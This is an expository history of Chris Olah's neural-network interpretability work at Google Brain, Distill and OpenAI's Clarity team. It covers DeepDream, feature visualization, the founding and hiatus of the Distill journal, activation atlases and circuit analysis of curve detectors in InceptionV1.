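# Chris Olah's interpretability work before Anthropic: Google Brain, Distill and OpenAI's Clarity team

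## Google Brain, 2015 to 2018: from DeepDream to feature visualization

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. Between 2015 and 2020 he worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, co-founded the web journal Distill, and then led the Clarity team at OpenAI. He has no university degree. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he described dropping out to support an acquaintance through a criminal trial, taking a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship (a grant for people under 20 who pursue their own projects), and learning about neural networks from the writer Michael Nielsen. A talk at Google led to a two-year internship. Most of his colleagues there built networks, but Olah mainly wanted to know how they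 worked, since they did things nobody could program by hand.

### Layers, channels and gradients

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, called weights, and adds up the results and a constant. In the networks discussed here, the neuron's output, called its activation, is this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels of an image as input, and each later layer takes the activations of earlier layers. The last layer gives a score for each class, such as "banana".

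A training algorithm, not a person, sets the network's weights. It runs millions of labelled images through the network and computes the gradient of the error, which gives, for each weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

Image networks use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Each neuron is therefore repeated across the image, and researchers call the full set of copies a channel. A layer's activations form a cube, with two axes for position and one for the channel.

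The most important network here is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. It has about 10,000 distinct neurons. Its middle layers have names such as mixed4a and mixed4e, and "mixed4e:55" means channel 55 of layer mixed4e.

An algorithm can also compute gradients with respect to the pixels. It holds the weights fixed and finds how each pixel should change to raise a chosen activation. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced this idea in 2009, and all the work below depends on it. In the notation of *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), if f(x) is the activation for image x and η is a small step size, the update is

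x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

### DeepDream

In *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka applied this procedure in two ways. One started from random noise and changed the image to raise the score of a single class. This did not work well until they also required the image to have statistics like those of natural photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Recognizable bananas then appeared, which surprised them because the network had only been trained to tell classes apart.

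In the images for "dumbbell", every dumbbell came with a muscular arm. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it, and proposed visualization as a way to catch such mistakes in what a network learns. They did not measure how much the arm contributed to the classification, so the example offers only a plausible hypothesis about the network.

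The other version, which made the post famous, started from a photograph and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected in it. It did this by maximizing the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. Since the derivative of a² is 2a, the most active neurons are amplified most strongly, which creates a feedback loop. If a cloud slightly activates bird detectors, the first step makes it look more like a bird, which activates the detectors more, and repeated steps produce a detailed bird. Amplifying lower layers produced strokes and ornament, while amplifying higher layers produced whole objects. Google soon released the code under the name DeepDream, and artists began using it.

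Olah was an intern at the time, and he credits Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer, with discovering DeepDream. According to 80,000 Hours, he heard Mordvintsev give a talk on the early results, dropped his other projects to join in, and then found that the method also worked for single classes. He compared DeepDream to a distorted piece of glass from before the microscope was invented, which enlarged parts of the picture although its discoverers did not yet understand what they had. He has also recalled many false starts in his first three or so years of trying to understand networks, including visualizing very small networks and concentrating on dimensionality reduction (compressing many numbers into a few that fit on a plot). He then needed roughly another two years to understand DeepDream well enough to see how to use it as a scientific tool.

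### Feature visualization

The tool appeared in Distill in November of the second year after DeepDream. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, replaced the layer-wide objective with narrower ones. Most of their images maximize one channel z, averaged over all positions:

find the image x that maximizes A(x) = mean over positions (i, j) of a(i, j, z)

Choosing a single neuron at one position, or an output class, as A gives other kinds of picture. For classes, Olah and his coauthors got better images from the raw scores than from the probabilities computed from them. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the scores of all the other classes, although they acknowledged that probabilities may just be harder to optimize.

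The main reason "Feature Visualization" gives for synthesizing images, instead of searching the dataset for photographs that activate a channel, is that synthesis can isolate what causes the activation. A channel that fires on photographs of dogs might respond to the eyes, the fur or the grass behind the dog, and photographs tend to contain all of these together. An optimized image should contain only what raises the activation. Later experimenters tested this claim, and I report their results below.

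Plain optimization typically fails by filling the image with high-frequency noise, patterns that change sharply from pixel to pixel. The channel responds strongly to this noise, although nothing like it occurs in photographs. *Feature Visualization* links the noise to adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a network misclassify them. It also identifies checkerboard patterns in the gradient as a likely contributor. These patterns form when the gradient passes back through layers that move their filters several pixels at a time or keep only the largest value in each small window.

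Researchers had tried many remedies, and the article sorts them into three families:

- Frequency penalization punishes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step. It removes noise but also discourages real edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns which survive such changes can grow.
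- Learned priors confine the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

The article's own biggest technical contribution was a change of coordinates. In natural images neighbouring pixels are correlated, and most of the variation is in low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark. Olah and Mordvintsev therefore described the image by its Fourier components (waves of different frequencies that add up to the picture) and scaled them so that all frequencies have equal energy. Write the image as x = F⁻¹(s·z), where z holds the numbers to optimize, F is the Fourier transform and s is a scale that shrinks as frequency rises. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, a plain gradient step on z changes the image by

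Δx = η F⁻¹(s²·F(g))

Every frequency in the gradient is multiplied by s², so high frequencies grow slowly. They can still appear, and the best possible image is unchanged, but the search takes a different route and is likely to end at a different local optimum. Colours needed similar treatment, because red, green and blue values also rise and fall together. The team measured those correlations in the training set and used a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of factoring a correlation matrix, to obtain uncorrelated colour coordinates.

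The three authors could not tell whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or also acted as a hidden regularizer. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests that the only difference was speed. But the new coordinates also reduced high-frequency patterns when every other regularizer was off.

The published recipe runs for 2,560 steps with Adam, a common optimization algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.05. Each step applies the following operations in order:

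1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

### Diversity, and the neuron for cats and cars

One optimized image can mislead, because a channel may respond to several things and the search will settle on one. The remedy was to optimize several images at once and reward them for differing. For each image the method computes a Gram matrix, borrowed from work on artistic style transfer, which records how strongly each pair of channels fires at the same places:

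Gᵢⱼ = sum over positions of aᵢ·aⱼ

It then adds a diversity term to the objective, equal to the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of every pair of images. The objective is higher when the images activate the target channel through different textures and shapes.

For mixed4a:143, the single image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. But some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture was the better description. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and split a category in unnatural ways.

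The diverse images for mixed4e:55 were harder to interpret. They showed cats, foxes and cars, which no single description covers, and *Feature Visualization* concludes that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. An alternative is to treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and to look for meaningful directions in that space. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black and white mosaic. Random directions sometimes seemed interpretable too, though less often than single neurons. But Olah and his co-authors admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose directions. Neurons like mixed4e:55, which they soon called polysemantic, became a research problem for Olah's later team at OpenAI.

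According to the article, Olah drafted most of the text and made the first versions of most of the interactive diagrams. Ludwig Schubert refined the diagrams and visualized every channel of GoogLeNet for the appendix. Mordvintsev wrote the code that all the experiments are based on and introduced the diversity term. In earlier work, he had also discovered that evening out the frequencies in the gradient transforms the images. Olah recognized this as a change of coordinates, and the two developed it together.

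### The Building Blocks of Interpretability

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined pictures of what channels detect with two other techniques. The aim was to explain what the network does with each detection, which the pictures alone don't show. The paper started with the semantic dictionary, which pairs each neuron's activation with a visualization of that neuron. A reader can then see a floppy ear instead of just learning that neuron 538 fired a little.

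Attribution then estimates how much a detection contributed to the output. The team used a simple linear approximation:

contribution ≈ activation × (rate at which the output rises with that activation)

Using attribution, the team could trace how detecting a floppy ear raised the score for "Labrador retriever". They could compute attribution for a channel, for a position in the image, or between two hidden layers. But a single image produces tens of thousands of activations, too many to inspect one by one. To reduce the number, the team flattened the cube of activations into a table of positions by channels and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table with a few additive groups. Each group combines channels that fire together at certain places. The groups fit only one image, so they have to be recomputed for each new one.

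"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" includes a section on how far its methods can be trusted. It treats attribution between adjacent layers as sound because the mapping there is nearly linear. Across several layers, inputs can interact, so the credit each one gets may depend on the order in which they are counted. Olah and his coauthors did not think this problem dominated even there, because they had found attribution between high-level features and the output much more consistent than attribution to the input image. They also noted that GoogLeNet's neurons seemed unusually meaningful and that they did not know why, which leaves it unclear how far the work generalizes.

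The idea again began with Mordvintsev, who built prototype interfaces in 2015. Olah generalized them in early 2017 and added attribution, and Arvind Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces with design help from Shan Carter. Olah and Satyanarayan announced the work in Google Open Source's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They also released Lucid, the visualization library that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had written, along with notebooks that reproduced the images in a browser. Outside researchers could now test the method and apply it to other networks.

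### Tests of the method

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a channel, either synthetic ones made with the 2017 method or photographs that strongly activate it. They then picked which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs worked better again in a second experiment with 23 people, even when participants saw only one reference image (about 73%, against 65% for synthetic images). Experts did no better than lay people.

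These results support the method in that people do learn something from the synthetic images. The 2017 article's choice of examples did not make the method look better than it was, since hand-picked channels scored only slightly, and not significantly, higher than random ones. But the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended only as a baseline, helped people more than the synthetic images did. That comparison matters because most users want to know how a network behaves on natural images, even if photographs naturally help people to judge other photographs.

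Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the claim about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two versions, each with a 90 by 90 pixel patch covering a different place. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the channel more, which someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to do. Across 323 crowdsourced participants, those who saw no reference images scored 60%, those with synthetic images about 67%, and those with photographs or other alternatives 66 to 67%. Synthetic images thus had no measurable advantage over the alternatives in showing causes, the one respect in which theory had favoured them.

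In a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether the pattern was specific to one old network. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every model where they compared the two. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was also the smallest, at 6.8 million parameters. Part of the gap may be due to tuning, because researchers had developed the visualization method mainly on GoogLeNet.

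*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticizes the test itself, giving an example in which the weakly activating pictures suggest corn. A participant can rule out the corn photograph and answer correctly without any idea of what the channel detects. A control experiment therefore replaces the strongly activating pictures with uninformative ones. If the test measured only understanding, scores should fall to 50%. If the objection is right, the scores above overstate how well people understood the channels, whichever images they saw.

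In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues compared activations inside InceptionV1 instead of testing human participants. They made visualizations for output classes, fed them back into the network, and measured how closely the activations in each layer matched those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only after that. A synthetic image of a cat therefore activates the "cat" output largely through a different path from a photograph of a cat. This is strong evidence against treating a visualization as a typical input, although the test covered only units in the final layer and the 2017 article dealt mostly with channels in the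 middle layers.

The same paper also makes a mathematical argument. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. If they guess the midpoint for every other image, their error is at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because another network with the same two extremes can always respond differently to other images. This result concerns the worst case, and the 82% in the earlier experiment shows that real visualizations carry information in practice. They also showed that someone who controls a network can change its visualizations while barely affecting its behaviour on photographs. They advised using the method to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside dataset examples. Olah's group had also recommended using dataset examples.

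### What became of the recipe

Researchers still use the 2017 method. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions that stand for human concepts, and reports the familiar high-frequency artifacts when the search is not regularized. The method works less well on larger networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a successor, MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency at that of a typical image and optimizes only how the waves line up. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that both methods produce repetitive patterns that are hard to read on modern architectures. Instead of maximizing activation, they match the distribution of activations in real reference images, and the results did better in their user study. Using real images brings back the problem of correlation, since grass behind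 a bird can appear in the picture of a beak detector. To keep such things out, they weight each activation by its relevance to the target.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why the trade-off keeps returning. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) the activation of a feature. Among all distributions that reach a given average activation, the one closest to natural images is proportional to

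p(x)·exp(β·s(x))

where β sets how strongly activation counts. Taking logarithms shows how the 2017 method fits in: it looks for the single image that maximizes β·s(x) plus a regularizer, with blurring or jitter as a rough substitute for log p(x). Zhou and colleagues instead draw many samples from the distribution with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They also no longer visualize neurons. Their targets, in the vision model DINOv3, are features found by a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had not known how to choose such directions in 2017.

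## Distill, 2017 to 2021: a journal for clear explanations

"Feature Visualization" and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" both appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah started with Shan Carter, his colleague at Google Brain. Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal in *Distill* in March of that year, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research (a research lab attached to the start-up investor Y Combinator) and others. A few articles had already gone online in 2016. Carter and Olah wanted a place for work that machine learning conferences had little room for, such as new explanations of known ideas and interactive diagrams.

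### Research debt

Olah made the case for the journal in *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay that Carter illustrated. It compares learning a field to climbing a mountain that every generation of researchers makes taller. Olah and Carter thought much of the climb unnecessary, though researchers tend to be proud of it. In programming, technical debt is the mess that quickly written code leaves for whoever has to change it later. Research debt is the equivalent in science, where results accumulate with poor explanations, awkward notation and half-digested ideas.

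The essay borrows the term "interpretive labor" for the effort of getting an idea from one person to another. Either the author or the reader can do this work, but the author does it only once, while each reader has to repeat it. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total.

The same reasoning gives a limit on the size of a field. Suppose that each of N researchers wants to understand all the others, that explaining one's own work costs a hours, and that understanding one colleague's work costs b hours. Each researcher then spends

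a + b(N − 1)

In a field of N researchers, the total time spent explaining grows in proportion to N, and the total time spent understanding grows in proportion to N². If each researcher has T hours available, spends a hours explaining their own work and needs b hours to understand each colleague's, they can keep up with everyone only while N is at most 1 + (T − a)/b. With T = 520, a = 20 and b = 5, the limit is 101 people. If everyone spends 40 hours explaining and this halves b, the limit rises to 193. Beyond the limit, people specialize and the field fragments. The formula is only a rough guide, because real researchers never try to follow everyone, but it shows why effort spent on explanation should save more time in a larger field.

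Few researchers wrote such explanations. In Olah and Carter's experience, many wanted to but had no career path, training or role models for it, because their colleagues did not regard it as research. Olah and Carter thought that people wanting their results to look difficult was a minor factor. They also argued that a good explanation often changes the idea itself, and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. A field therefore can't leave the job to non-experts or to a single textbook author.

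### The journal as an adapter

Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), based on long conversations with Olah, describes the credit system the founders hoped to get around. Machine learning departments and labs hired and promoted people for conference papers, which reviewers judged mainly by whether they beat the previous best score on a standard test, or benchmark. People who made tutorials or interactive visualizations often got no credit unless they also wrote a conventional paper about them.

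Olah explained to 80,000 Hours that Distill was designed so that its articles could take almost any form, while a hiring committee would still see publications in an academic journal. The editors therefore set up peer review, registered the journal with the Library of Congress, and gave articles the permanent identifiers that scholarly databases use. They also rejected articles that substantially duplicated a formal publication elsewhere, so that nobody would mistake a Distill article for a blog post accompanying the real paper.

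Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, named Olah and Carter as the founding editors and the main people behind the project. Nielsen, who had earlier taught Olah about neural networks, sat on the steering committee. Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI was also a member, according to Brockman and Karpathy (2017), in *Distill*. The editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs.

The editors ran the journal much like a software project. Authors wrote in HTML from a shared template and kept each article in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Reviewers posted their objections there. When an article was published, its repository and reviews became public, and readers could raise more objections. If an author ignored a serious one, the editors might display it in the article's margin. Distill's *Publishing in the Distill Research Journal* lists three criteria for articles,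 which are whether they advance the research community's discussion, whether they communicate outstandingly well, and whether they are honest about their results and weaknesses. The editors warned authors that a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. DSHR's Blog (2017) called the format a powerful way to explain algorithms, but noted that authors would presumably have to pay for the private repository during review.

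One of the editors' favourite examples was Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a variant of gradient descent in which each step keeps some of the speed of earlier steps. Readers can change the settings in its diagrams and watch how the algorithm responds. The editors reported in *Distill Update 2018* that Goh found gaps in his own understanding while building one of these diagrams. "Research Debt" predicts this kind of result, but one story chosen by the editors is weak evidence for it.

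The founders also set up a $10,000 prize for outstanding explanations published anywhere. Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy provided the initial $125,000, according to Distill's *The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* explains why the funder gave $25,000 of this. It hoped to encourage a culture of fully understanding machine learning systems, which might make harmful side effects less likely, and to meet researchers who could write clearly about the risks of advanced AI. It estimated a 60% chance that the prize would go ahead just as well without its money.

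### Studying networks as natural scientists study organisms

According to Hubinger, Olah also hoped for a field in which researchers improve models by understanding them, instead of trying many changes and keeping whatever raises the score. Much of the work in such a field would be describing existing models rather than building new ones, for example by cataloguing the structures that recur in different networks.

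Olah thought current researchers might switch to this work because it did not require the computing power of the largest labs, offered many easy discoveries, and appealed to traditional scientific values. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits and pathways and would find experiments on artificial networks much easier to run. But none of them could make the move unless they could build a career on the results, which he tried to make possible through Distill.

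Such a field would also need its own standards of evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) noted that some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods and others wanted user studies, like those that Borowski and colleagues ran on feature visualization. They proposed following natural science instead, by treating the network as an organism and making claims about it that an experiment could prove false. Someone who understands a small part of a network should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. However, these claims cover far less than the behaviour of the whole model.

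Sam Greydanus described writing for Distill in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*. Many conference papers find a shortcoming in earlier work and propose a fix, but he thought Distill articles read more like natural science, in which the author gathers data, analyzes it and reports the results. Olah had told him that Distill favoured such questions because there is "so much more to a neural network than its test loss", meaning its error on new examples. Greydanus recommended the experience but estimated that writing and review each took about twice as long as for a conference paper. He deleted his draft and started again a couple of times.

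### Readers, citations and critics

Distill's editors reported in their 2018 update that the journal had reached more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views by August 2018. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential work. Distill had published just 12 papers, so one or two popular ones could also have raised the average a good deal. Over 6,000 readers, about 3% of those who saw the links, had opened the notebooks that let them rerun an article's experiments in a browser. These figures show that Distill found a large audience, but not whether its authors gained any career credit, which was the purpose of the adapter.

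The editors acknowledged several problems. They had received 59 entries for the prize, some of them lecture series many hours long, and had not yet awarded it. They were spending 20 to 80 hours on mentoring for each article, and some authors had waited through slow and indecisive reviews. The community was so small that editors often had social ties to the authors they judged. In response, the editors stopped promising mentoring, added rules for conflicts of interest, and announced that Arvind Satyanarayan had joined as an editor.

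Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, had raised the conflicts of interest two months earlier in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). By his count, 21 of Distill's 26 authors worked at Google, and 12 of the 26 had been editors. The second number appears to count author credits rather than people, since it includes six articles by Olah, five by Carter and one by Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after his article came out. Anderson also found that Google owned the web domain, and he could find no record of the "independent organization" that Carter and Olah had announced. The editors did not answer his email. He liked parts of Distill, including its review through GitHub, but found it tempting to dismiss the journal as a corporate vanity project, and he urged the editors to separate it from Google.

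The blogger Stephen Downes replied that The Scholarly Kitchen largely represents publishing companies, and that researchers already took Distill seriously. Both claims may be true, but neither addresses Anderson's point about independence, since readers can value a journal whose editors have a conflict of interest.

The editors' answer was partly procedural. Under the rules after 2018, editors could not help review their own papers. An outside researcher independent of the authors handled the review instead, and Distill published that researcher's name with the article. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), the editors added that few people make interactive articles, so many of them naturally became both authors and editors. They considered the editors' articles one of the good things about Distill, and had declined to publish several of them only because of how it would look. This is a reasonable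 defence of the articles, but it doesn't answer Anderson's question about what legal body, if any, stood behind the journal.

### Discussion articles and threads

Distill also experimented with peer review. In 2019 the editors invited researchers to write short papers responding to a much-debated article, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", and published the replies together. Some respondents spent months on these papers, which were in effect reviews. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who wrote the original article, thanked the respondents in *Discussion and Author Responses* for experiments that replicated and extended the results. The editors concluded that reviewers will work far harder when they think a paper matters and when others will treat their reviews as scientific contributions.

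In 2020, Distill introduced the thread, a collection of short articles on one narrow topic, with critical comments from invited experts and an open Slack channel. The articles could report work at an earlier stage than a full Distill paper. *Thread: Circuits* (2020) explains that this suited Olah's team, by then at OpenAI, because the natural subject of a paper was one small family of neurons, far less than a machine learning paper normally covers. The editors thought the format might turn out to be either great or terrible, so they planned to try two threads and then reconsider.

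Anyone could suggest an article for the Circuits thread, but its previous authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. In practice, this gave Olah's team much of the control over a collection about its own research programme. The invited criticism was meant to balance that. Olah later told 80,000 Hours that the threads seemed to have been quite successful.

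### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. Olah drafted the closing essay with Nick Cammarata, Greydanus and Janelle Tam. They no longer believed that a journal like Distill could change how seriously most institutions took an article. They thought liberal institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones would not be swayed by such an unusual journal. Olah said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a journal might make the difference only for the small group of institutions in between.

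The founders had also misjudged why such articles were rare. In 2017 they had blamed a lack of recognition and support. Four years later they thought the main obstacle was the work itself, which takes a lot of time and an unusual mix of scientific and design skill. Olah gave the example of a tutorial that counts as much as an ordinary paper but may take five times as much effort. An author who cares about credit would still do better to write ordinary papers, so the people who make interactive articles are mostly those who badly want to. These conclusions rest on the editors' experience, not on any study of hiring or promotion, but they are more credible because they count against the editors' own project.

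Mentoring authors was the largest part of the editors' work, and it was hard to combine with running a journal. The editors spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, improving the diagrams and prose, which was about as much work as writing a short article themselves. Their advice often came too late, after the authors had made the basic decisions about an article. An editor who had championed an article for months then had to help decide whether to reject it. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have been fair credit for the work but would have created another conflict of interest.

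Several volunteers burned out. The essay attributes this partly to the conflicting goals and partly to standards nobody could keep up. As the editors tired, reviews slowed and came to resemble those of an ordinary journal. The editors worried that running Distill half-heartedly would discourage others from starting something better. They considered handing it over but felt too protective of its character. They now recommended self-publishing most articles on stand-alone websites, as the researcher David Ha had already done with Distill's template.

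### What remains

In *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay for the Topos Institute, Oderinwale (2025) found that no successor had replaced Distill. Each article had needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualization expert, and the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy. Oderinwale recommends reusable diagrams that authors can embed in their own papers, contributions from a wider community, and institutional support. She also gives academic incentives more weight than the departing editors did, arguing that such projects will mostly attract people outside academia unless those incentives improve. The two views are compatible if reusable parts can first reduce the work each article takes, because a modest reward might then be enough. Her description of Distill as a journal for clarifying existing findings is too narrow, since it also published original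 research such as "Feature Visualization".

As of late 2026, Distill is still on hiatus. Its front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, describes it in the past tense, as a journal that operated from 2016 to 2021. The articles are still online, and the template is open source. *Distill 2017*, a page in ML Anthology's index of machine learning papers, lists the five publications from that year.

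The thread format has outlasted the journal. Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic publish their interpretability research in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that builds on Distill's Circuits thread and carries papers alongside exercises, videos and informal notes. One note is Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a short essay of intuitions that few conferences would accept as a paper. Unlike Distill, the site belongs to a single company. Distill's editors had valued the journal partly as a neutral venue where researchers from different institutions could publish together.

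## OpenAI's Clarity team, 2018 to 2020: reverse engineering a vision network

Most of the articles in Distill's Circuits thread came from Clarity, the interpretability team that Olah led at OpenAI after he left Google. He was still announcing work for Google in 2018, and OpenAI listed him as one of its authors by March 2019. IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah*, a secondary source, dates the move to 2018. He left OpenAI around the end of 2020. On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving and planned a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". The announcement does not name Olah, but Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he and Olah left to start the AI company Anthropic.

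In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 conference talk, Olah listed four colleagues on the team: Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. According to Olah and colleagues, he began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018 and built several of the tools for doing so. Goh extended this work and found the first pattern that recurs across circuits. Cammarata then traced much larger circuits and studied curve detectors in detail, while Schubert analysed another family, the high-low frequency detectors. Petrov built much of the software with Schubert, Cammarata and Shan Carter. Chelsea Voss contributed to later articles.

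Carter's affiliation is less clear. OpenAI described him as a Google co-author in March 2019, "Zoom In" gave his affiliation as OpenAI in March 2020, and Olah's slides from later that year listed him among "friends at other orgs". The simplest explanation is that he joined OpenAI after March 2019 and had left by the time of the talk.

### Activation atlases

In March 2019, OpenAI announced activation atlases, which Olah and Schubert made with Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson at Google. Feature visualization had mostly shown what single neurons detect, but neurons work in combination, and there are far too many possible combinations to inspect. An atlas shows the ones that real images produce. To make one, the researchers:

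1. ran a large set of photographs through the network and recorded a layer's activations at one position in each;
2. used dimensionality reduction to place these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together;
3. divided the map into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell;
4. made a feature visualization for each average.

Dimensionality reduction had been one of Olah's early false starts, but it became more useful once each point on the resulting map had a picture people could interpret.

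One atlas showed how a network tells woks from frying pans. Much of this was unsurprising, since woks are rounder and deeper, but the network also treated noodles as evidence of a wok, presumably because the two often appear together in photographs. The team tested this by adding noodles to the corner of an image, which fooled the network 45% of the time. In 2015, the arm attached to every dumbbell had suggested the same kind of mistake, but this time the researchers measured its effect. OpenAI's announcement gives no comparable figure for adding an unrelated object, so some of the 45% may come simply from altering the image. Other attacks that people designed using the atlases worked up to 93% of the time.

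### The three claims of "Zoom In"

"Zoom In", the essay that opened the Circuits thread in March 2020, proposed studying a network one neuron and one weight at a time. It makes three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
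3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality hypothesis.

Olah and his coauthors called their claims speculative and stated them strongly on purpose. They compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong.

A direction can be a single neuron, in which case the connection between two features is just the weight between two neurons. For combinations, let n₁ and n₂ list how much each neuron contributes to the two features, and let W be the table of weights between their layers. The connection is then

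n₁Wn₂ᵀ

Most of the team's examples used single neurons, which are much easier to find than meaningful combinations.

### Do curve detectors detect curves?

The team's best-studied example was a family of neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each one responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in a particular orientation. Researchers already agreed that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or cars. Curves lie somewhere in between, so they made a good test case. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

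1. Feature visualization reliably produces curves.
2. Photographs that strongly activate a neuron contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect ones.
3. The neurons respond to drawn curves near the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When someone gradually rotates a photograph, one detector stops firing as the next one starts.
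5. The weights leading into the neurons form a recognizable algorithm for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons use the detectors to build circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. A person who sets the weights by hand, following the same algorithm, gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

Olah and his coauthors again treated feature visualization as proof of what causes a neuron to fire. Drawn curves are better evidence because the experimenter can change the angle or radius and leave everything else alone. The arguments also support one another, since a neuron that responded to something else that tends to appear with curves would be unlikely both to pass the tests on drawings and to have weights arranged in a curve.

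These results don't rule out a rare second function for curve detectors. Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 photographs for one curve detector without seeing its activations. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve. But most of its activations were weak, and many of those images had no curve that he could see. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity, weighted by how strongly it fired. The team thought labelling errors explained part of the rest, because they found faint curves when they looked more closely at some of the "unrelated" images.

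### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Curve detectors in mixed3b take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Since the connection is a convolution, each pair of neurons has a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. The later neuron's activation at position p is

max(0, b + sum over k and d of w(k, d)·aₖ(p + d))

where k runs over the earlier neurons, d over the 25 positions in the grid, and b is a constant. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

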